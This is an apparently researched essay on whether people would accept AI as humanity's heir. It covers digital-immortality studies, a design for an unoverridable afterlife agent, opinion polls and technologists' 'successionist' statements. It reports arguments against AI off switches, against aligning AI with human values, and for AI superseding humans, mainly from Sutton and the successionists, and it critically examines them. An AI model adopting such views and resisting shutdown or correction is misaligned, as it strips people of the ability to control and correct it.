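The broad users were clearly more accepting than the other two groups but not reliably more afraid of death, which suggests that familiarity with the technology matters more than fear. The evidence is weak, however, because the groups account for only about 6% of the variation in acceptance. A comparison between groups also cannot show whether, within each group, the people who feared death most were the most accepting.

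The broad users also included the fewest atheists and held the strongest Buddhist and Daoist beliefs. This is some evidence against the idea that religious people have less need to literally survive through technology, although a questionnaire on Buddhist and Daoist attitudes does not measure confidence in an afterlife.

Mou and colleagues also asked participants to imagine four futures and describe how they felt about each. Of the feelings about living for ever in one's own body, 67% were negative, and participants reacted to it worse than to ordinary death, which suggests that they did not simply want to defeat death. Feelings about digital immortality were the least negative of the four, at 38% negative, 34% neutral and 28% positive. The fourth future was "digital death", in which a person dies and all their accounts and data disappear too. One participant described this as a release from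 the demand to remain on record. Everyone read the four descriptions in the same order, which may have affected the answers.

Other research does connect fear of death with approval of mind uploading, the transfer of a mind into a computer. *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018), by the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues, found more acceptance among people who were more anxious about death and among those who knew a lot of science fiction. People who valued purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn uploading. *The Dark Path to Eternal Life* (2021), also by Laakasuo and colleagues, found more approval among people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends.

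If fear of death does make people favour uploading, that would be unsurprising, because uploading promises that they won't die. But it wouldn't show that fear makes them want an heir, and disgust and a taste for science fiction have little to do with legacy.

### Leaving an agent

A replica answers when somebody talks to it, but an agent would act without being asked. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes in detail how a person might leave an agent behind. It is a speculative design, a realistic mock-up built to see how people react. Visitors to the project's website can draft a will for an agent and watch a simulation of it, but the agents are never activated.

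The design has three stages. While alive, a person answers an AI interviewer's questions about what the agent may say and to whom, what money it may use, and how long it may act. The person can return to revise the answers. When the person seems to have died, anyone may file a claim of death by putting down a deposit. Witnesses and official records strengthen the claim, and any authenticated sign of life cancels it. Once the death is established, the will can no longer change and the agent takes control of the money. The agent runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain and no single party controls, so no relative, court or company could override it. It could switch to newer AI models, but the will would still bind it.

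To last indefinitely, the agent can spend only what its endowment earns. Suppose someone leaves $20,000, which earns 4% a year, and the agent costs $1,200 a year to run. The endowment provides $800 a year, so the agent has to cut back to simpler duties unless someone adds $400 a year or another $10,000 of capital. Hu and Long allow anyone to add to the fund. One of Lei and colleagues' participants had already raised this problem, saying she was an ordinary person without the means to maintain a replica for generations.

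The wishes in Hu and Long's first observations are varied. One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photographs for ever and retouch the bad ones, because "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive." This wish is almost entirely about reputation. Another participant, from a Chinese family that honours its ancestors, wanted the agent to bless the grandchildren at the spring grave-sweeping festival. Unlike a dead ancestor, the agent could spend any money the grandchildren offered in return, using it for its own upkeep.

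Some religious participants already expected to continue in some form after death, but still saw uses for the agent. Some Buddhists wanted it to keep giving to others in their name, so that they would be reborn into the good it had already done. Some Christians were happy for it to do charitable work and would let it speak about them, but never as them. One participant who regretted a past wrong asked whether an agent that kept making amends could change what awaited them after death.

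The observations are early, and Hu and Long don't report how many people they come from. The website is presented as a service and interviews visitors the way a consultant draws out requirements from clients who don't yet know what they want, so some of these wishes may not have existed before the interview.

Hu and Long raise a serious objection to their own design, an agent that nobody could override. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and *The Trial* survives because Brod refused. Such an agent would have burned it. The common law limits how long a trust can last because lawyers feared that the dead would govern the living indefinitely, and the agent would escape that limit. If somebody's death releases money, others may also have a reason to cause it.

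The objection applies to generativity too. McAdams's second step is letting the gift go, and someone who makes their will unalterable never does this. Such a will is therefore close to Kotre's self-extending form of generativity, even when the agent does charitable work.

### Writing for the models

In January 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen announced that he had begun "writing for the AIs", according to a New Yorker article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025). One of his reasons, which he called "less secular", was immortality. In *If you are reading this, AI, please be kind*, Cowen argued that even famous thinkers are eventually forgotten, but that AI models will have digested much of his work and built a model of how he thinks. His great-grandchildren could then ask AI what he thought about a topic instead of paging through old books.

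Cowen writes for AI partly because he hopes to be remembered. The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* reports that he also wants to increase his influence over the world and teach AI about things he cares about. He thinks everyone who publishes is writing for AI anyway.

The blogger Sean Goedecke wants only influence. He has written a great deal to get his ideas into the training data early, so that models will pass them on to other human readers. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen advises such writers in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*. He argues that a new model has little to learn from a text that an older model could have produced. He therefore sees a place for quick, passionate rants and for really good explanations, but not for mediocre writing that has been laboriously polished.

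That standard would exclude most of what people want to pass on. The diary of the man in Lei and colleagues' study matters to his children because he wrote it, even if thousands of other diaries say much the same. A model trained on all of them might be no different without his. He would pass on more through a replica, or through a grandchild who reads the diary.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubts more than the practical side. In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, which appeared in November 2025, he writes that the practice ought in theory to be one of the most influential things a writer could do, but that it leaves him "mostly muddled and occasionally creeped out". He separates three aims:

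1. A writer may want to help models learn what he knows.
2. He may present arguments for his beliefs in the hope that AIs will come to share them.
3. He may want AIs to model him in enough detail to recreate or simulate him later.

The first two are about influence. The third comes near literal survival, but only if the writer thinks the simulation would be him. Cowen expects something similar to happen with his work, but he recommends it for the sake of descendants and future fans, so in his case it is remembrance.

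Alexander has some first-hand evidence that the first aim can succeed, since chatbots occasionally answer his questions by referring him to his own old posts. He is more sceptical about the second. Goedecke agrees with him that writing to shape the personality of future AIs is pointless, and suggests that even the most persuasive person in the world might not succeed. One likely reason is that a model is trained on arguments for almost every position, and its developers then train it further to behave as they choose. A writer who wants to affect AI's values might have more success working for a developer.

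LINGUIST List notes that many creators, by contrast, want to keep their work out of training data. A novelist who objects may want to be remembered as much as Cowen does, but she would rather people read her books.

### People on the receiving end

Almost everybody in these examples wants to reach people. Goedecke sees models as a way to reach other readers, and the ancestor's agent depends on grandchildren who are willing to pay for it. Lei and colleagues asked participants when a replica should be deleted, and eight would let the living decide. A factory worker in his sixties guessed that his might last three generations and said its meaning would fade once nobody wanted to use it. In terms of the founder's example, he gives roughly zero weight to a replica with no people around it.

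Three participants would have liked their replicas to last permanently, though they had worries such as upkeep and reputation. But someone could want their own voice to last a thousand years without caring whether anything carries on science, music or the Catholic liturgy, and a person who cares a great deal about those might find talking replicas ghoulish. So wanting to outlive oneself through AI is a poor guide to whether a person would accept AI as humanity's heir.

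The writers who share Alexander's second aim come closest to treating AI as an heir in its own right, because they want it to hold their convictions, as a teacher might want a pupil to. But this doesn't mean they want it to replace anyone. People who expect to share the world with powerful AI systems have reason to hope those systems pick up decent values, and Cowen asks them in his title to be kind.

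## Would most people accept AI as humanity's heir?

Most people probably would not accept AI as humanity's heir, judging by recent American polls, although pollsters have mostly asked related questions. Legacy motives are common. In experiments by Zaval and colleagues and by Zha and colleagues, even participants who had not been prompted to think about a legacy scored above the midpoint on questions about these motives. If such motives were enough to make an AI heir attractive, the idea should appeal to ordinary people too.

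Legacy motives could still have an effect even if the public were hostile to AI as an heir. A person might like the thought of machines carrying on human science but be too afraid of them to want it. Public hostility would show, however, that most people need more than a legacy motive to welcome an heir of this kind.

### What people mind about extinction

Accepting an heir in humanity's place also means accepting the end of humanity. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) examined how bad people think human extinction would be. According to the abstract, the research had 2,507 participants from the British public, the American public and British students. In a preliminary study of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and participants felt strongly that it needs to be prevented (6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7).

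The main studies used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most put no catastrophe first and the death of everybody last. These participants then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everybody dying.

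Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between nobody dying and most people dying than between most people dying and everyone dying, since the first step involves most of the deaths. He thought the second difference was greater, because only the death of everyone also destroys humanity's future. Schubert and colleagues say that people who share his view find extinction "uniquely bad".

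They also gave other participants different versions of the question. One was about zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it avoided extinction, and a fourth described this future as better than today in every conceivable way. The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

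| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Promise of a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Reminding people of the long-term future roughly doubled the share of the public who found extinction uniquely bad, and telling them that this future would be wonderful more than tripled it. So most people seem to think first of the victims, but many also care about the far future once somebody mentions it.

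Nothing carries on in humanity's place in any of the five versions. The version with the wonderful future states that after extinction "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". The version with the simple reminder doesn't, so some of the rise from 50% to 77% may come from the thought of losing human culture. A supporter of AI heirs would reply that an heir could prevent that loss.

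The sterility version comes closest to a peaceful handover in which people stop having children. Even there, 83% of British and 92% of American participants ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. But a catastrophe forced the sterility on everyone, and nobody inherited anything.

An heir might console people who find extinction uniquely bad because it ends humanity's future. Suppose a participant counts only the deaths and the loss of that future. With eight billion people alive, 80% of them dying would mean 6.4 billion deaths. Extinction would add another 1.6 billion deaths and the loss of the whole future. She will find this further loss worse than the first 6.4 billion deaths only if the future matters more to her than 4.8 billion deaths.

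Suppose she values the human future at 6 billion. The last step is then a loss of 7.6 billion, more than the 6.4 billion for the step before it. If an AI carried on afterwards and she thought this half as good as a human future, she would lose only 3 billion of that value. The last step would then be a loss of 4.6 billion, less than the step before it, so her answer would change. Somebody who values the future at 2 billion would give the same answer with or without an AI heir.

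So an heir has most to offer the people who care most about the future. Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who regard reducing the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes as the most important cause. In the standard version of the question, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. By this reasoning, the people trying hardest to prevent extinction would also get the most comfort from an heir if prevention failed. Most of the public seem to have the deaths in mind, and an heir does nothing about those.

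### Respecting sentient AI and wanting to ban it

The Sentience Institute has surveyed American adults about AI since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) puts support for a ban on developing sentient AI at 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. The two figures for 2023 may differ because the institute ran two waves of the survey that year.

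The 2024 survey came before the reports of AI agents hacking into outside computer systems, so opinion may have hardened since. The institute surveyed people again in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), but the results don't seem to be out.

People who want to ban sentient AI may still respect it. In 2023, 71% of Americans agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, though only 38% supported giving it legal rights. Since a majority also supported a ban, many people presumably both respect sentient AI and want to ban it. They may want a ban precisely because sentient AI could suffer, much as people who respect wild animals may object to breeding them for pets.

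Support for a ban on sentient AI doesn't by itself show that people refuse to treat AI as kin. Pauketat reports that people's views on regulation, from slowing AI down to banning sentient AI, are predicted by perceived risk and by trust in government, the AI industry and AI systems. Trust and perceived risk are opinions about competence and danger, and people can hold them without any view about who should inherit the world.

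The survey has found less about where moral concern for AI comes from. People who read and watch more about AI tend to feel more of it, but this explains little. In 2024 Pauketat and colleagues asked two samples the same questions. One sample closely matched the American population, and the other came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The Prolific sample had more experience of AI but less moral concern for it. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI accounted for only about 4% of the gap in concern.

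In the nationally representative sample, 35% thought that sentient AI was possible, 25% thought that it wasn't and 40% were unsure. Most Americans would therefore be considering an heir that they aren't convinced could ever feel anything, which gives them little reason for the care that is part of generativity.

### Rejecting the hopeful futures as well

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. These questions present extinction as a danger, so the answers can't show whether anyone would mind it less if AI carried on human projects.

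A poll by the firm Blue Rose Research comes closer to answering this because it asked about futures that AI companies regard as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) gives some of the results from slightly more than 2,000 American adults. Of these, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. A world without work, which many people in the industry count as a benefit, appealed to only 20%. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right" as well as AI disasters.

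Her conclusion seems fair, though she is a critic of the industry's plans and the exact wording of the questions matters a lot. But the futures she describes all still have people in them. A mother may be happy to leave her house to her son and still object if he takes it over while she is living there. Americans who don't want AI to govern them might conceivably mind less if it took over after humans had gone. Still, it would be strange if many people who won't let AI make major decisions thought of it as a natural heir to everything.

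Support for ruling out superintelligence varies with the question. In the Blue Rose poll, 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a September 2026 Data for Progress poll of likely voters, 68% of whom supported a bill that would pause advanced AI development until there were new rules and permanently ban superintelligence. Some of those supporters may have cared only about the pause.

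Wording also affects answers to the simpler question of whether to stop AI. Teslo reports that 58% would push a button to stop AI from advancing, whereas CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few want to stop AI completely. People may be willing to halt AI's progress without wanting to give up the AI they already have. Most respondents to the CBS News and YouGov poll thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries. So Americans mostly want to use AI and keep it under control. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten think it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

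Age offers a rough check on whether generativity makes people friendlier to AI. Erikson placed generativity in middle age, so if it drew people to AI, older adults should be less hostile than young ones. They were slightly less hostile in the ABC News poll, where 53% of people aged 40 and over called AI bad for society, compared with 65% of people under 30. But CBS News found that views didn't closely follow age, and young people have a simpler reason to be hostile, since they have more of their working lives ahead of them. CBS News also found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways.

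Another obstacle is distrust of the people developing AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone could accept an AI heir in principle and still refuse one trained by those companies.

### When a group fears for its future

Collective angst is psychologists' term for the worry that one's own group may have no future. In an early set of four studies, people felt more of it after reading about a physical or symbolic threat to their group's survival. French Canadians who saw English Canada as such a threat were more eager to strengthen their own group. Jewish people who thought about the Holocaust, or whom the researchers had reminded of it, were also more eager to strengthen theirs.

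If people see AI taking humanity's place as this kind of threat to humanity as a group, they will probably want to protect humanity. They might want to have more children, keep decisions in human hands or ban the technology. A promise that AI would preserve human culture might not calm them, because in these studies a physical threat was enough to cause collective angst.

Not every threat causes collective angst. In *Will We Be Harmed, Will It Be Severe, Can We Protect Ourselves?*, Québécois felt it when they thought that harm to their group was likely and severe and that the group couldn't protect itself. Many Americans may see AI this way. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press, in an article published by the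 Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Losing what makes a group distinctive can also threaten it. *One day we might be no more* (Wohl, Giguère and colleagues, 2011) studied how such a threat and people's identification with the group affect their wish to protect it. This bears on AI because University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found in July 2026 that 64% of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. In the same survey, 66% thought it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30% agreed with both.

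Technologists who call AI our descendant are in a way trying to bring it inside our group, so that its success counts as ours. If people accepted this, there would be no threat and no reason for collective angst. But calling AI our descendant also blurs the line between humans and machines, and people who already worry about that line might find this more threatening than calling AI a tool.

If a French Canadian woman's grandchildren all grow up speaking only English, she has descendants, but her people may be disappearing. The French Canadian studies suggest that many people in her position would see this as a loss. With an AI heir, her language and songs might survive with no descendants of hers to sing them. The studies didn't include anything like that outcome.

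The evidence for applying this research to AI is thin. Wohl and colleagues' three studies had 42, 60 and 94 participants, and studies that small can reliably detect only large effects. The groups studied were also peoples with a living rival, which humanity has never had. People who don't identify much with humanity as a group may feel nothing at the thought of its replacement.

Threats don't always make people defiant, either. For *Extinction Threat and Reciprocal Threat Reduction*, researchers varied what Israelis believed about their country's ability to cope with a nuclear-capable Iran. The threat made participants less willing to compromise with Hamas but more willing to compromise with the Palestinian Authority. Perhaps frightened people seek a compromise when they think the other side might keep to it. The American wish to develop AI faster than China is somewhat similar, because fear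 of China seems to make people accept the risks of AI.

### Calling AI humanity's children

A limited search found no experiment in which researchers described AI as humanity's children and then measured whether people would accept being replaced by it, although one may exist. The closest study found was *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), whose participants answered the same questions in two surveys. Some questions were about replacing workers, such as whether people would still want children's main teachers to be human in ten to twenty years. These questions touch on generativity, but accepting an AI teacher is different from accepting AI as a replacement for humanity, because a parent who is content with an AI tutor still expects there to be children to teach.

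The polls can't replace this experiment. Their questions are mostly about the speed, danger and control of AI, and someone may worry about all three without having an opinion on what should happen after humanity. The polls also don't randomly vary how they describe AI, so they can't show whether people would be more accepting if AI were described as humanity's child. And they measure only the combined effect of a person's reasons. If 67% dislike an AI-run future, some of them may find the idea of a legacy appealing but have fears that outweigh it.

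Researchers could adapt Schubert and colleagues' method. Every participant would read that people gradually stop having children and die out without suffering. Some would read that nothing carries on, others that machines carry on human science and art, and others that AI systems described as "humanity's children" do so. If the word "children" appeals to legacy motives, it should raise acceptance most among people who scored high on those motives beforehand. If it raises acceptance equally for everyone, the word may just make AI sound friendlier.

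If 25% of people accepted replacement by machines and 35% accepted replacement by "children", the experiment would need about 330 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and many more to test whether it depended on legacy motives. In 2024, 57% of Pauketat and colleagues' Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of their nationally representative sample. An experiment on Prolific might therefore make Americans look more willing to be replaced than they are, though this would probably distort the comparison between wordings less.

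## What reasons do technologists give for calling AI our descendants?

Most Americans don't want AI to run the world, but a few prominent technologists say they would accept an AI successor or even welcome one. The author David A. Price called them "cheerful apocalyptics" in a 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes his view that their position is niche but has influential believers. If generativity or the wish for a legacy draws people to this position, we would expect some of them to mention it when they explain their views.

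Technologists give five main kinds of reasons for calling AI our descendants. Some say AI will carry on something of ours, such as our culture or our minds. Some take pride in humans having made it. Some talk as parents do, about letting AI go its own way. Others say the universe will be better with such minds in it, or that AI will take over no matter what anyone wants.

The wish to live on through AI is close to symbolic immortality and the impact motive, while pride in having made AI is close to the reputation motive. Talking about AI as a parent would suggests the caring side of generativity. People can also appeal to cosmic value or inevitability without any legacy motive.

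The table sorts statements by eight well-known people.

| Speaker | Statement | Main reason | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, roboticist | Machines will carry human culture on without human biology, and we can be proud when they call themselves our descendants (1988 book) | Being continued | Credit for creation |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer | Robots will inherit the earth, but they will be our children, and evolution's work must not go to waste (1994 essay) | Being continued | None |
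| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Human intelligence, by then mostly non-biological, will spread through the universe (2005 book) | Being continued | Cosmic value |
| Larry Page, co-founder of Google | Digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution (2015, as a listener recalled it) | Cosmic value | Inevitability |
| Guillaume Verdon, physicist | The universe favours larger and smarter civilisations, and intelligence need not stay biological (2022 manifesto, with a co-author) | Cosmic value | Inevitability |
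| Richard Sutton, AI researcher | Making AI is like having children, and it would be fine for humans to give way to something better (2025 interviews) | Cosmic value | Parental care, credit for creation, inevitability |
| Daniel Faggella, AI entrepreneur | Humanity should build a "worthy successor", because moral value will not always depend on human bodies (2025 interview) | Cosmic value | None |
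| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX and Tesla | Spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for the species that started it (2026 post) | Credit for creation | Cosmic value |

Four of the eight technologists rely mainly on cosmic value, three on being continued and one on credit. None relies mainly on parental care or inevitability, though Sutton uses both. Another reader might sort some of these differently, especially Musk's post, which is one sentence long.

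The three technologists who want something continued were writing between 1988 and 2005, and the others made their statements in 2015 or later. Technologists' reasons may have changed over time, but eight statements are too few to show it. The earlier statements also come from two books and a magazine essay, which gave more room for explanation, while most of the later ones come from interviews, a birthday party and a social media post.

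### Carrying on something of ours

The best-known version of the descendant framing is in Moravec's *Mind Children*. He argued that human culture still depends on human bodies, but that machines do more each year to maintain it. Eventually, he thought, machines would pass culture from one generation to the next without us, and humans would fade away like aged parents. In Kotre's terms, this is cultural generativity in which the recipient is a machine. Moravec also expected people to take pride in these descendants, so he appealed to credit as well.

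Minsky asked in Scientific American whether robots would inherit the earth, and answered that they would, "but they will be our children". His reason was that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that it is our job to see that their work does not end in meaningless waste. He comes closer than anyone else in the table to expressing a duty to the dead. Someone who feels that duty might accept almost any heir rather than have none.

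Minsky's essay also deals with death. He opens by complaining that people's health often fails before they gain the wisdom and wealth they want, then discusses replacing worn-out parts of the body and eventually the brain. Moravec's book describes a robot surgeon that transfers a patient's mind into a computer a little at a time. So both men described machines as children and also hoped that people might themselves survive.

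Kurzweil expects even more continuity. Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be “Human”*, quotes his forecast that "vastly expanded human intelligence (predominantly nonbiological) spreads through the universe". He calls this intelligence human even though most of it will not be biological, so by his description humanity survives and has no heir. Bakewell, a humanist, objects that such visions treat our present humanity as something to leave behind.

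So all three men who appeal to being continued also imagined people surviving through technology, although Dechesne and colleagues' results suggest that people who expect to survive in person should care less about an heir. The three may have wanted both because they were not sure the technology would arrive in time for them, or because they saw little difference between a person who has become a machine and a machine that has learned from people. In Parfit's terms, both are connected to the original person, but to different degrees.

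The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of these ideas, thinks the wish to survive in person is the more common one. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that most people in this part of Silicon Valley want "posthumans" to replace our species, but want them to be transformed versions of human beings. They hope to merge with machines or upload their minds, and many reject a handover to AI systems that are not extensions of themselves.

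Torres does not say how many people fit this description, and a critic has some incentive to make a group sound more united than it is. But if the description is right, these people mostly want literal immortality, and Moravec's image of ageing parents who fade away would not appeal to them.

### Children without an off switch

In 2025, Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told Price that making AI was like having a child. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore quotes him asking whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. Sutton complained that much of the discussion about AI assumes people want to control it.

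This statement is the closest in the table to Erikson's idea of generativity. It resembles the caring form of Kotre's parental type, in which parents let a child develop in its own way. But parents also control small children and spend years teaching them not to hurt people. If a grown son becomes violent, most parents would want the police to be able to stop him. So parents have ways to prevent harm even without an off switch, and people who want to control AI are asking for something similar.

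The comparison also works only if the machine has interests of its own. Killing a child is wrong because of what the child loses. If an AI system has no welfare, turning it off is more like stopping a car, and there is nothing wrong with wanting to be able to do that. Sutton may believe that advanced AI will have interests, but comparing it to a child doesn't show that it will.

Sutton then gives a reason that has little to do with parenthood. He told Price that nothing about humankind is sacred, that most species go extinct, and that people may not always be "the most interesting part of the universe". If humans were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he thought it would be OK for them to go. A father might die to save his daughter, but he would do it for her, not to make the universe more interesting. Sutton's talk of children expresses an attitude to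 AI, but his argument for letting humans go depends on what would make the universe better.

Sutton also talked about offspring on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, after explaining why he thought succession was inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity and can decide the matter for everyone.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
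4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The successors could be AI systems or AI-enhanced people. Sutton said it felt to him like a choice whether to regard them as our offspring and be proud of them, or to decide that they are not us and be horrified.

If seeing AI as kin is a choice, it does not explain why he expects succession or finds it acceptable, because he reached those conclusions separately. Calling AI our offspring is a way of telling people how to feel about something he thinks will happen anyway. A wish for a legacy could still influence him, since a person free to choose between pride and horror may choose whichever is more satisfying, but in his account it would do so only after he had reached his conclusions about succession.

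### What the universe would gain

Page is the earliest of the people in the table who rely on cosmic value. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing at Musk's 2015 birthday party that digital life was the "natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". According to Slashdot's excerpt from Price, Page thought that restraining digital minds would be wrong and that the best minds should be left to win. These are Tegmark's memories of a conversation, so they are weaker evidence of Page's views than his own writing would be.

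Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. In a 2022 manifesto, which he published under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, he and a co-author argued from thermodynamics that the universe tends towards larger and smarter civilisations and that people should go along with this tendency. They wrote that the movement has no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence and life. But a physical tendency towards an outcome does not make that outcome good.

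Faggella makes the point about biology more crudely, telling Price that the "eternal locus of all moral value" would not be opposable thumbs. His podcast's page, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, describes its subject as what comes after man and how people should define and create a worthy successor. On this view, an AI with no experiences and no aims worth having would presumably not qualify, however much human culture it had stored.

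A thought experiment separates this reason from a legacy motive. Suppose that humanity dies out and the galaxy fills with splendid digital minds, but another species built them and they never hear of us. Someone who cares only about cosmic value should be just as pleased as if we had built them, while someone who wants a legacy should be disappointed.

Minsky would have to be disappointed, because the work of life on Earth would have been wasted. Faggella's remark about thumbs gives him no reason to be disappointed, since moral value is no more likely to depend on who the builders were than on what hands they had. Sutton's talk of pride suggests that he would mind a little. These are inferences from a few sentences by each of the three men, who might answer differently if asked.

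The argument from cosmic value also fits badly with calling AI our descendants. Jaron Lanier, a founding figure in virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that some AI researchers think ordinary people can't be trusted on this subject. He said these researchers believe a "reprehensible mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI, when humans should get out of the way. They object to partiality, but partiality is also why "our children" matter more to us than other people's. Someone who thinks it is a prejudice to favour their own species can't consistently argue that AI deserves the future because it is ours.

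Technologists who don't care about family themselves might still talk about children because it persuades listeners who do. In that case, the framing is better evidence of what the audience wants than of what the speaker wants.

Landymore objects that these technologists treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone, yet also suppose that it has an important role in the history of the cosmos. That isn't quite a contradiction, because builders need scaffolding to put up an arch and then take it down. But the objection does point to the appeal of the stepping-stone idea. Becker thought people want a role that gives their lives lasting significance, and having started the universe's next stage would be a grand one. Someone who talks only of cosmic value might therefore still enjoy the thought of having been needed.

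Musk's post of 5 October 2026 is the clearest example. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes him as writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has nothing more to do. In 2014, Musk had written that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. He now calls success what he once hoped humanity would avoid.

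In the post, humanity gets credit for starting something larger than itself. This doesn't quite mean that Musk wants AI to replace humans, since superintelligence could spread to the stars while people stay alive on Earth, but Torres reports that many people read it that way.

### The "worthy successor" meetings

Faggella has organised events around his idea. At one in June 2025, about 100 people met in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025), a summary of a Wired report. AI experts and philosophers discussed the idea that advanced AI might become so morally and intellectually superior that it should guide the future of life.

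Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes an invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium. It opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, telling the gathering that he wants AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing. So the speakers did not all want a successor, and the guest list would be a poor way to count successionists.

People who accept the word "successor" may mean different things by it, judging by the title of Faggella's podcast episode with Joe Carlsmith, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. For Carlsmith, the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI. It could be full of people, and calling it humanity's successor would be no stranger than calling modern Spain the successor of medieval Castile.

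In a passage that Torres quotes, Samuel defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is "our rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution. She explains that they think it wrong to hold AIs down, or even to align them with human values, because they believe AIs could become our moral superiors. This reason again appeals to cosmic value, since the heir inherits because it is better than we are. It does not have to resemble us, remember us or continue anything we started. Refusing to align AI with human values would also make it less likely to carry those values on.

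A parent could accept that last point and say that children ought to form their own values, but would usually still expect them to keep much of what they learned at home. Among the people in the table, Moravec comes closest to that expectation, since he thought human culture would pass to the machines.

### If it will happen anyway

Someone can also expect AI to take over without feeling pride or kinship. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with a man building AI at one of the big laboratories who expected a superintelligence to rule over humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thought that nobody could stop it any more, and that it was much better than his worst fear, that everyone might die.

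Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, but she writes that this way of thinking is not unusual there. The man was not a successionist, since he did not call AI a child or an heir and he expected people to still exist. But his case shows that people can work on such systems, and accept that the systems will take over, for reasons unrelated to legacy. Some of those who call AI our descendants might have begun with the same resignation and found a more cheerful way to describe their resignation. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly suggests that people close to AI development look for stories in which their work makes them heroes.

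Many AI researchers accept part of this reasoning. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey from June and July 2024, in which 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. The survey did not define artificial general intelligence, and someone can believe that such AI will exist without believing that it will replace people.

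Researchers who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable). So a belief in inevitability can lead to impatience or fear, but it does not by itself make people think of AI as their child.

### Legacy arguments in 493 interviews

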